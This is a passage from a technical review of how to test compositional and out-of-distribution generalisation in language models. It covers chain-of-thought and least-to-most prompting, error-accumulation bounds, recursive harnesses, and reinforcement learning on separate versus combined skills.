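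It is also unclear how much of the original difficulty came from scarce training data. Befunge-98 had fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace, yet prompted models did best on Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace. These languages are also hard for people. A new language designed for ordinary use would better separate the effect of scarce data from that of a difficult design, and *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes a benchmark for one such language, Cangjie. An agent that explored the documentation and tested its code did better than models fine-tuned on Cangjie or given relevant extracts. The researchers note that the agent's success depends on good documentation.

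### Open data and small models

When training data is public, testers can search it for the combinations they want to test. Some versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, have public training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* used test images whose objects never appear together in the pretraining data, and showed that CLIP's accuracy on them could be predicted from how often the individual objects appeared in that data. Testers without access to the training data can't make this check, so they can't tell whether a model failed an item because the combination was new or because one of its parts was rare.

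When a model's training data isn't available, some researchers use a known dataset in its place. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues sorted the items in three benchmarks by whether the same combinations occur in COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. They also built artificial images for which they knew exactly what was new, and accuracy on these fell steadily as more of the combination was unseen. The artificial images are the stronger evidence, because a combination missing from COCO may still have been in the training data.

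Searching training data is hard even when the data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to convert their 260 gigabytes into embeddings, which covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. They also say it would be unfair to consider Olmo 3 unusually contaminated, since they could find the duplicates only because its developers published the data.

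Training a model from scratch removes the uncertainty about what it has seen. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, wanted inputs that were certain to be unfamiliar, so they trained a model with 25 million weights on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors. They fed the model text one character at a time so that an error could not change how the text was divided into tokens. Misspelled stories were then new to the model in a way the researchers controlled. Most experiments on SCAN and COGS have the same advantage. These experiments show what a model with a given design and training method can learn, but applying the results to a model thousands of times larger requires further evidence.

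### The dispute over what counts as out of distribution

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the usual definition of "out of distribution" no longer works for web-scale models that take both images and text. Older tests used categories that were absent from training, but a model trained on the open web has no fixed list of categories, and outsiders usually can't see its data. They therefore count an object as out of distribution if models are likely to have learned little about it, either because it is incidental to the scene or because it has an unusual form.

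Lin and colleagues found such objects by using models that score how well an image matches a description and picking cases with unexpectedly weak matches. This makes the test practical, but the selection accounts for some of the result, since items that are hard for one set of models are likely to be hard for others. They also report that their items overlap very little with the training data of open models, which is better evidence of novelty than weak matches are.

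Suresh and colleagues propose using a model's internal activity to measure how unusual an input is for that model. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a small language model's activity into separate features. When every word in a story had a typing error, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text. Their measure combines the number of active features with the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activity. It works without the training data but requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

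An unusual input may still resemble text in the training data. Suresh and colleagues also added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With errors in 5% of words, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Web text is full of typing errors, so these questions were hardly outside its training distribution in the ordinary sense. So neither strange internal activity nor a drop in accuracy proves that a combination was absent from training.

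Sharma and colleagues make the more modest claim that public code in their languages is very scarce compared with mainstream code, which anyone can check. They do not claim that the languages are formally out of distribution, because they can't inspect the training data of the strongest agents. This seems the most defensible approach to a model whose training data is secret, since the tester can only give evidence of how rare something is likely to be. "Out of distribution" still has a definite meaning when the tester names the dataset, such as the fine-tuning set or a published corpus.

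One can also argue that the question no longer matters, because developers can try to bring every common task into the training distribution, and a model trained on everything its users want doesn't need to generalise far. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a reasonable goal, but say that developers who pursue it should disclose this when they report benchmark scores. They add that even perfect performance on cases that fall between familiar examples may not be equivalent to handling something new. The argument is strongest for tasks that millions of people share, and much weaker for a company's private programming language or internal file formats, which developers can't train on without access to them.

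## Testing direct answers and step-by-step answers separately

Pruthi and colleagues' direct models, which output only the final answer, scored 0% on new sequences of lookup tables, while their step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A direct model must compute the answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and if the combination is new, it has not been trained on the overall mapping from input to answer. A step-by-step model applies one function, writes down the result and continues from there. It may have been trained on each step even if the full sequence was not in its training data.

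*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) illustrates this with translation. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one. It can still translate English into German by writing the French translation first.

Anyone who reports a compositional test has to say whether the model could write out steps. Many current models reason at length before answering unless the tester prevents it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) got direct answers to arithmetic problems by telling models to write "no reasoning, just the number". It also found that filler tokens, which carry no content, raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5. Comparisons of direct answers should therefore keep any such extra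 text the same for every model.

### Least-to-most prompting

Lake and Baroni's best network scored 20.8% on SCAN's length split. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues reached 99.7% on the same split by prompting a pretrained model, without further training (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022).

One prompt has eight examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones, and a second has 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. In an example from Drozdov and colleagues, the model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. To translate "look around right thrice", the model only has to repeat its answer for "look around right" three times.

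Zhou and colleagues compared this with a prompt that gave only commands and answers, and with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, which also showed the intermediate steps. All three models are early ones from OpenAI.

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

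The chain-of-thought prompt showed steps and contained the same 14 translations as the least-to-most prompt, so the gain from least-to-most prompting came from splitting the commands.

The result is weaker evidence of length generalisation than it looks, because the prompt supplied help that Lake and Baroni's networks never had. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of the whole language, and one of their examples shows how to split "look around right thrice and walk". The length split excludes phrases of this form from training, as *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) also notes. The result does show that a model with the rules and a method for splitting commands can apply both to much longer commands.

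The model also wrote short Python expressions such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded, so it never had to write 48 actions in a row. This can't explain the differences between prompts, because all three used the same notation. In most of the test commands it still got wrong, the model treated "after" as "and". In the others it miscounted repetitions, for example writing nine turns where it needed twelve (four times three).

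### Computation graphs and multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent ones. They described each problem by a computation graph, in which every intermediate value is a point with arrows from the values used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which lead to 343. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain of calculations from the input to the answer.

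GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. GPT-3 was then fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplications to give the answer directly. In a separate run, it was trained to write out the whole computation graph, including the intermediate steps. Both versions were nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes and graph depths they had trained on, but did badly on larger or deeper ones.

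"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) concluded that transformers solve multi-step problems by "linearized subgraph matching", meaning that they reuse pieces of calculation from training instead of applying a general procedure. The researchers counted how often the full calculation behind each intermediate value had appeared in the training data, and these counts were higher for problems that the models got right. But this is only a correlation, and the calculations that recur most often may also be the easiest.

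Another of their findings is more convincing. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from the fine-tuning data, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written work that contained at least one error. The model can't have got those answers by carrying out its written steps correctly. This is another reason to score the steps as well as the answer.

The multiplication scores are out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that by July 2026 most models solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, although frontier models still could not handle five digits this way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight digits and failed at 15. They presumably wrote out steps, since eight digits is far beyond what models can do directly.

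### How small errors add up

Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake, which can by itself explain some of the decline in accuracy. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, that is about 61% if p is 99%, and about 95% if p is 99.9%.

Suppose a model is trained on five-step problems and tested on 50-step ones, and it gets each step right 99% of the time in both cases. Its score would still fall from 95% to 61%, because a longer problem has more steps that can go wrong. A tester might mistake this drop for an inability to combine familiar steps in longer sequences.

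Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

The task length H that a model has a 50% chance of completing is about 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 693 steps if it does so 99.9% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step, which would hardly show on a test of short problems, therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

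Dziri and colleagues prove a version of this argument that allows for lucky recoveries. If a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and returns from a wrong value to the right one with probability at most c, its chance sₙ of being right after n steps satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

As calculations get longer, the limit on accuracy falls towards c/(c + ε), where ε is the model's error rate and c is the rate at which it recovers from errors. The proof assumes that c is much smaller than ε, so nearly all long calculations fail. But if ε is 1% and c is 5%, accuracy levels off at about 83%. A model that checks its work may recover far more often than it would by luck, so the proof does not show that long calculations are out of reach for it.

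The same arithmetic also weakens their reading of the models' mistakes. They distinguish local errors, where the model miscalculates from correct values, from propagation errors, where it calculates correctly from wrong ones. Propagation errors were usually more common, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models could do single steps but not compose them. But a single early slip makes most later values wrong, and these count as propagation errors even if the model performs every later step correctly.

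### Separating accumulation from other failures

A tester can use the score on short problems to estimate how much accumulated errors would lower the score on long ones. Zhou and colleagues also gave code-davinci-002 lists of words and asked it to join their last letters, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". Twelve words need about three times as many steps as four, so if the error rate per step stayed the same, the score for twelve words should be roughly the cube of the score for four.

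| Prompt | Four words | Twelve words, expected | Twelve words, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.2% | 59.7% | 31.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 83.1% | 74.0% |

Accuracy was lower than accumulation predicts by about 28 points for chain of thought and 9 points for least-to-most prompting, so individual steps became less reliable in longer lists. Accumulation accounts for most of the decline under least-to-most prompting but less than half of it under chain of thought.

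Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to find out why steps become less reliable. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each common word in it. In each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

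The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors a model's record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long record, and the largest were nearly perfect when every earlier answer was correct, but past errors still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were not affected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

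As a control, testers can correct the intermediate result before each step and score only that step. If accuracy stays high, the model can do the steps in their new order, and the low score on the whole task comes from errors accumulating across steps or from the model doing worse after its own mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the models they tried could add more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step. The models date from 2025, and the task is simpler than most because a model can add numbers in any order. But the results undermine the advice in *Faith and Fate* to use transformers only where a few steps are enough.

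Harder material shows a similar pattern. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) uses university science problems with solutions from instructors. Strong models often got individual steps right but failed to carry correct intermediate results through long derivations.

### Two studies of chain of thought

Accumulated errors don't explain failures on problems of only two steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) found such failures in language models they trained from scratch on strings of letters. The main experiments used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so "APPLE" becomes "NCCYR". The other moves the first letter to the end, so "APPLE" becomes "PPLEA". The models wrote out the string after each operation.

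When the training and test data used the same pair of operations, the models got 100% of new strings right. When they trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they scored 0.01%. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. Stray symbols in the question lowered accuracy too. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

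The more detailed results suggest a narrower conclusion. When the withheld pair was "move, then move", the models always got the intermediate string right but almost never got the final answer right. They could move a letter, but in training, a move in second place had always followed a letter replacement. This is a gap in module coverage, and it is severe because each pair makes up a quarter of the combinations when there are only two operations.

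In another run, the models were trained on one order of the two different operations and tested on the reverse order. All their answers were right, but all their intermediate strings were wrong because the models had carried out the operations in the familiar order. This still produced the right answers because the two orders are composition equivalent, meaning they give the same result for every string.

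Fine-tuning also fixed the failures quickly, even when only about 0.015% of the training data were examples of the new combination. Zhao and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models depend on familiar patterns, but it also suggests that the models were missing very little.

Liang and colleagues reached a far more favourable result by looking at the steps instead of the whole task. Let T be the number of steps and k the number of tokens in each. The loss is a penalty for giving the right token a low probability, with a maximum of B. Rᵢ is the average loss on step i when the model starts from the correct intermediate result, and R is the average loss on the final answer. Their theorem states that

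R ≤ (Bk / ln 2)(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The proof starts from the fact that if the final answer is wrong, the model must have made a first error somewhere, with everything before it correct. The model always writes the token it gives the highest probability, so when it writes a wrong token, the right one had a probability of at most one half. The loss at that point is therefore at least ln 2, or (ln 2)/k when averaged over the k tokens of the step, so first errors must be rare if the loss on every step is low.

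The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step. With 50 steps and a 1% chance of error at each, that limit is 50%, while the actual chance is 39.5% if errors are independent. The theorem doesn't require independence, and it holds no matter how badly a model does after its first mistake. But the limit grows with the number of steps, so it is useful only when errors at each step are very rare.

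The theorem has two further assumptions that matter for testing. The text the model reads before each step must contain everything the step requires. And we can use training data to estimate the size of the step errors only if the training steps come from the same distribution as the steps in the target task. Liang and colleagues extend the result to steps from a different distribution by adding, for each step, the largest possible difference in loss between the two distributions. If the steps are very different, this term is so large that the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

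Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound, but theirs compares whole problems. The bound is the training loss plus a term proportional to the distance between the training and test distributions, measured from 0 to 1. When a test consists entirely of withheld combinations, the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss, so it is consistent with a collapse on new combinations but doesn't predict one.

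Liang and colleagues tested their account by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on chains of five operations, such as "reverse" and "rotate", applied to strings of symbols. At each step, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations. The table shows accuracy on new chains.

| Training chains | Steps written out | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
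|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 operations | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 operations | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

They also kept one operation out of the longer training chains and showed it only on its own. With written steps, accuracy on chains of nine operations was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. When the written steps left out the remaining operations and the current input, average accuracy on chains of seven fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. This supports the assumption that each step needs complete information.

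The other assumption seems to hold less well for the longest chains. The model scored 99.3% on three operations and would have scored about 98% on nine if its error rate per step had stayed the same, but it scored 79.3%. One likely reason is that a model trained on chains of three has never seen a list of eight remaining operations, so the early steps of a long chain are not quite familiar.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhao and colleagues mostly tested steps made unfamiliar by a new neighbour, a new string length or a stray symbol, while Liang and colleagues kept the steps close to those in training. The models differed too, but Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models were also small and trained from scratch, and they succeeded with better coverage. Good coverage of the individual steps seems to matter more than pretraining.

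### Hiding the rest of the text

A familiar step can become unfamiliar because of the text around it. A model that writes a chain of thought normally reads everything it has written so far, so in a long problem each step comes with a longer context than any in training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with recursive ones. When a recursive model reaches a subproblem, it starts a new context containing only that subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer.

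The task was to evaluate expressions like add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Both kinds of model used the same six-layer transformer and trained on the same calculations, but the recursive model saw only the current subproblem at each step. The researchers limited the length of the written calculations in training, then tested the models on longer ones.

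| Length relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

On problems within the training length limit, the two models' performance is indistinguishable. Just beyond that limit their performance differs, and on problems more than twice as long as the limit, the chain-of-thought model does about as well as guessing a digit at random.

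Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. They prove that a slightly larger chain-of-thought transformer can imitate a recursive one, so it could learn the right rule. But its input also includes the rest of the calculation, which may allow a simpler rule that fits all the training data. To test this explanation, they built training sets in which an earlier intermediate value always equalled the final answer, then removed that pattern from the test problems. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the earlier value as its answer on 92.7% of the test problems. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, scored 87.3%.

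The researchers planted the shortcut where only one of the models had access to it, so this experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often. They also prove that if a model has learned a rule simpler than any that uses the subproblem alone, its training data contains at least one step that it gets right in context but wrong when given only the subproblem. In ordinary tests, a tester can look for such cases by taking subproblems out of long calculations and presenting them separately.

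Recursion helps a model only by removing irrelevant context. It doesn't help with subproblems that are new. The recursive model's accuracy dropped on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. The training data also marked where each subproblem began and ended, so neither model had to discover how to divide up a calculation.

### Harnesses

Most deployed agents get this kind of help from a harness, the program around a language model that controls what text goes into each model call and which tools the model can use. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied one called the Recursive Language Model, not to be confused with Yang and colleagues' small transformer, in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. The harness stores a long input as a variable in a Python session. The main model never receives the whole input at once,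 but writes code to inspect parts of it and can send pieces to other language model calls.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on six kinds of task, with and without harnesses, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the model was trained to find two items in 32,000 to 64,000 tokens of text, then tested on finding eight items in 2 to 4 million tokens. With the recursive harness, scores on long tasks rose closely in line with scores on short ones during training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long ones. As with the first-noun network, the system that generalised worse scored higher on familiar material.

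Zhang and colleagues explain the result by saying that every call remains "locally in-distribution" even when the whole task is new. They use the term loosely, for any prompt that the model can reasonably handle, whether or not it resembles the training data, so the calls in a successful run are in distribution almost by definition. They do offer some independent evidence from a task that involves labelling many short texts, where the individual labels were about as accurate in the long tests as in training.

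Some of the generalisation comes from ordinary code. A short program that searches a document works as well on a million tokens as on a thousand. A simpler harness without calls to other models also generalised well on tasks that such a program can solve. The recursive harness did best on tasks that required judgement about many pieces of text. Another harness, Pi, learned methods that work only at short lengths, such as writing out long intermediate lists by hand.

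The learned behaviour carried over less well to tasks with a different structure. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score in the recursive harness only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers also fine-tuned the original model on example solutions to synthetic problems instead of the short tasks, and this version averaged 58.5. However, they had designed the synthetic problems with the benchmarks in mind, so the larger gain is weaker evidence that the model generalises to unfamiliar tasks.

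They also chained whole tasks together. They chose 87 benchmark problems that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and had it solve four in a row, with two attempts at each. If chaining didn't make the problems harder, the model should have completed at least 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), but it completed 55.2%. After further training to solve one problem and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting this strategy in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the figure to 47.2%.

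### Whether the model gets the credit

One can object that the harness does the composing. The Python session stores intermediate results, repeats operations exactly and passes values from one call to the next, all of which networks have trouble doing. In least-to-most prompting, people even worked out how to split the commands. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept these results, since a program that stores symbols and applies operations to them is a classical system, even if a network carries out some of the operations.

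One can reply that a harness achieves little without a capable model. With the same least-to-most prompts, one model scored 99.7% on SCAN and another scored 60.7%. On Zhang and colleagues' eight benchmarks, the recursive harness raised the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's average score from 30.5 to 46.1, but lowered the older Qwen3 model's from 22.6 to 15.3. The model in the recursive harness also decides how to split the task and writes the code. People rely on outside help too, and we usually accept that someone can multiply eight-digit numbers even if they need a pencil to do it.

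Both sides are partly right, because they are assessing different systems. It helps to ask what divides the task into steps and what stores the intermediate results.

| System | What splits the task | What keeps intermediate results | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing visible | The network's internal activity | The network can combine these parts in one pass |
| Chain of thought | The model | Text that the model rereads | The model can choose and carry out the steps in sequence |
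| Least-to-most prompting | The model, following human examples | Later prompts | The model can apply a given method of splitting to new cases |
| Recursive harness | The model, by writing code | A program | The model and harness together can handle the new task |

To find out how much the model and the harness each contribute, a tester can run the same model with and without the harness, and then run the harness with a weaker model. The tester can also give the model the correct steps in a separate run. If accuracy then rises sharply, the model could do the steps but could not identify them. A company choosing an agent may only need the complete system's score, if it will use the same harness. A researcher who wants to know whether a network has learned to combine operations internally also needs the score for direct answers, which in 2026 is often still close to zero on long tasks.

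## Testing whether training on separate skills yields their combination

Suppose a developer trains a model on problems that need only skill A and on others that need only skill B. Such problems take less work to write and mark than ones that need both skills, so the developer wants to know whether the model can now combine the two. A tester first gives the model new A problems and new B problems, which is an i.i.d. test of each skill, and then problems that need both.

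Recent versions of this experiment mostly use reinforcement learning, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO compares a group of the model's answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong.

Fu and Liu's results on SCAN, COGS and CFQ suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills, but differences in what their training sets contained explain much of the disagreement.

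### Training on the parts alone

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with competition-style mathematics. For each pair of skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 problems of each kind and tested it on problems designed to need both. After training, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills. On the combined problems, it gained about 6 points or less in most cases, and it did not improve when the skills were finding common factors of whole numbers and finding roots of polynomials.

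However, these combined problems require more than the two skills. Sun and colleagues avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. For the pair with no gain, one test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that had practised finding real roots could not find it that way. The usual method for whole numbers also works on polynomials, but the model would have to realise this and carry out polynomial division, so a failure may reflect a missing third skill.

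The model had not mastered all the separate skills either. In another pair, training raised its accuracy from 13% to about 83% on counting the pieces of a polygon cut by rotated diagonals, but only from 6% to 22% on calculating how often a letter pattern occurs in a random word. Its score on problems combining the two skills rose from 5% to 20%, close to the 18% or so we would expect if each problem required one success of each kind. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two skills in training with another, the gain was 5 points or less, so the original pair may have helped. But each combined test had only 20 to 50 problems, so the 15-point gain could represent as few as three problems.

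*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses compound tasks that consist only of atomic ones. In an atomic task, the model performs one operation on a data structure. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 4, 3], because positions count from zero. In a compound task, the model performs several operations and returns the final result. The paper represents each task as a dependency graph, with a point for every use of a skill and an arrow wherever one use needs the output of another. The graphs fall into three levels.

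| Level | Structure | Task | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One skill repeated in a chain | Insert several items | Staying correct over many steps |
| II | Several skills in a chain | Insert and delete items in a random order | Switching between skills |
| III | Branches that merge | Build a segment tree | Combining results from separate branches |

A segment tree stores a summary of a list, of each half, of each half of those halves, and so on. To summarise a section, the model needs the summaries of both halves, and one of them may be far back in the model's working.

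He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. Length means the initial size of the data structure and, in the compound tasks, also the number of operations.

Atomic training gave small gains on compound tasks at Level I and little or nothing at Level II. At Level III, the accuracy of the model trained on atomic tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as problems got longer. Compound training greatly improved compound performance, and at Level II it improved atomic performance about as much as atomic training did. Compound training therefore helped with atomic tasks much more than atomic training helped with compound tasks. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same asymmetry at Level II.

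Two features of the design exaggerate this contrast. A compound problem contains five to ten operations, so in the same number of training steps, the model trained on compound problems got several times as much practice at each skill. At Level III, the original model was already almost perfect on atomic tasks, so most of its groups of answers would have been entirely right and atomic training could hardly have changed it. The Level III result still shows that a model can be nearly perfect on atomic tasks and fail on compound problems.

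He and colleagues also found the asymmetry in a small experiment with tool calls, in which a model trained on requests that need one call did badly on requests that need several. But the calls within a request can be independent, as when a user asks for the weather in several cities. The model may have learned to stop after one call, which is a different problem from being unable to pass a result from one step to the next.

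Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning does teach models to combine skills, but they got a similar result when they trained on the parts alone. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, "func_16" removes repeated neighbouring letters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in view. They then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant.

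After further reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of problems with two nested functions and almost none with three or more. If its only errors had been independent mistakes on individual functions, it would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems (0.9²).

The errors suggest a different cause. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. More than half ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and over 35% misread how the functions fitted together. Practice on single functions may teach a model to treat every problem as if it had only one function, much as networks trained on short outputs learn to stop early. A tester could easily check this explanation by telling the model to apply the functions one at a time.

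### Why a high score on the parts guarantees little

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails at a compound task. Let ε be its error rate on atomic tasks. A "situation" is a skill together with its input, or a set of these if several steps are available at once. Then

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

C measures how well the atomic training data covers the situations that come up in compound tasks. For each situation, we divide the average number of times it occurs in a compound task (assuming no earlier mistakes) by its share of the atomic data. C is the largest of these ratios.

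Suppose the compound tasks have ten steps and the model gets 1% of atomic tasks wrong. If the atomic training data contains every situation in the same proportions as the compound tasks, C is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of compound tasks, which is ordinary error accumulation. Now suppose every compound task includes one particular situation, such as a deletion just after a certain insertion, that makes up only 1% of the atomic data. C is then at least 1/0.01 = 100, and the bound rises to 100%. The model could fail every compound task while scoring 99% on the atomic test, because all its atomic errors might occur in that one situation.

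Switching between skills tends to produce inputs that are rare in atomic training, which makes C larger at Level II. Level III adds situations that never occur in atomic training. When two branches are ready, the model has to choose which to work on. Atomic tasks never involve such a choice, so even a perfect atomic score guarantees nothing about performance at Level III.

Generalizing in the reverse direction, from chains to atomic tasks, is easier because the first step of a chain is an atomic task. If a mistake in that step always ruins the final answer, a model that gets 95% of chains right must get at least 95% of first steps right. This guarantee covers only atomic tasks that resemble the first step of a chain.

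The argument also assumes that a model is equally accurate at a step whether the step stands alone or is part of a longer problem. Experiments with hidden context by Yang et al. showed that this can be false, and He et al. acknowledge that the assumption makes their bound optimistic. The bound concerns what a score guarantees, and a model could transfer its skills well without that guarantee. The theory is therefore consistent with the experiments but does not predict their results.

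### Training on some of the combinations

Yuan and colleagues got much better results when they used reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions. They divided the functions into two sets, trained on combinations of functions from one set and tested on combinations from the other, so the model had practised the test functions only on their own. It scored 64% on combinations of two functions, about 30% on three and 15% on four.

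Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems worked far worse. Accuracy was 15% with two functions and never more than 2.6% with three, so training on combinations was not enough in this setting. Even the better model lost accuracy faster than error accumulation predicts as functions were added. Its 64% accuracy with two functions would imply about 51% with three, but it scored lower.

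Some of this learning carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning on string problems alone. Practice that included two-function problems raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while practice on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. This fits the idea that practice with combinations teaches a model to treat a problem as a series of steps.

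*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary mathematics problems, chained so that the answer to one is used in the next. A model with 4 billion weights scored 40.3% on chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on separate problems, and 69.4% after training that included chained pairs. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%. The scores after training on separate problems show that a pretrained model can do some chaining without reinforcement learning on chained problems, perhaps because its earlier training data contained many multi-step solutions.

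The tests with three or four functions, and those with three chained problems, used longer chains than the training did, so they tested new combinations and greater length at the same time. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers and classified each solution by the shape of its expression. They counted rearrangements such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) as one shape, so that reordering an expression did not make it count as new.

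They then removed the shape A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number shape that extends it. Before training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, could write these shapes but almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them. After practising whole puzzles rather than separate operations, it used the missing shapes correctly, beginning with the three-number one. Addition and division still appeared in other shapes in the training data, so this is a fair test of new combinations at a familiar length.

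Park and colleagues tested length separately, by counting the puzzles a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Models of all three sizes solved 94% to 98% of puzzles with four numbers, 68% to 75% with five and 41% to 45% with six. This scoring is generous, because a model that was right on only 5% of its attempts at each puzzle would still solve about 81% of the puzzles.

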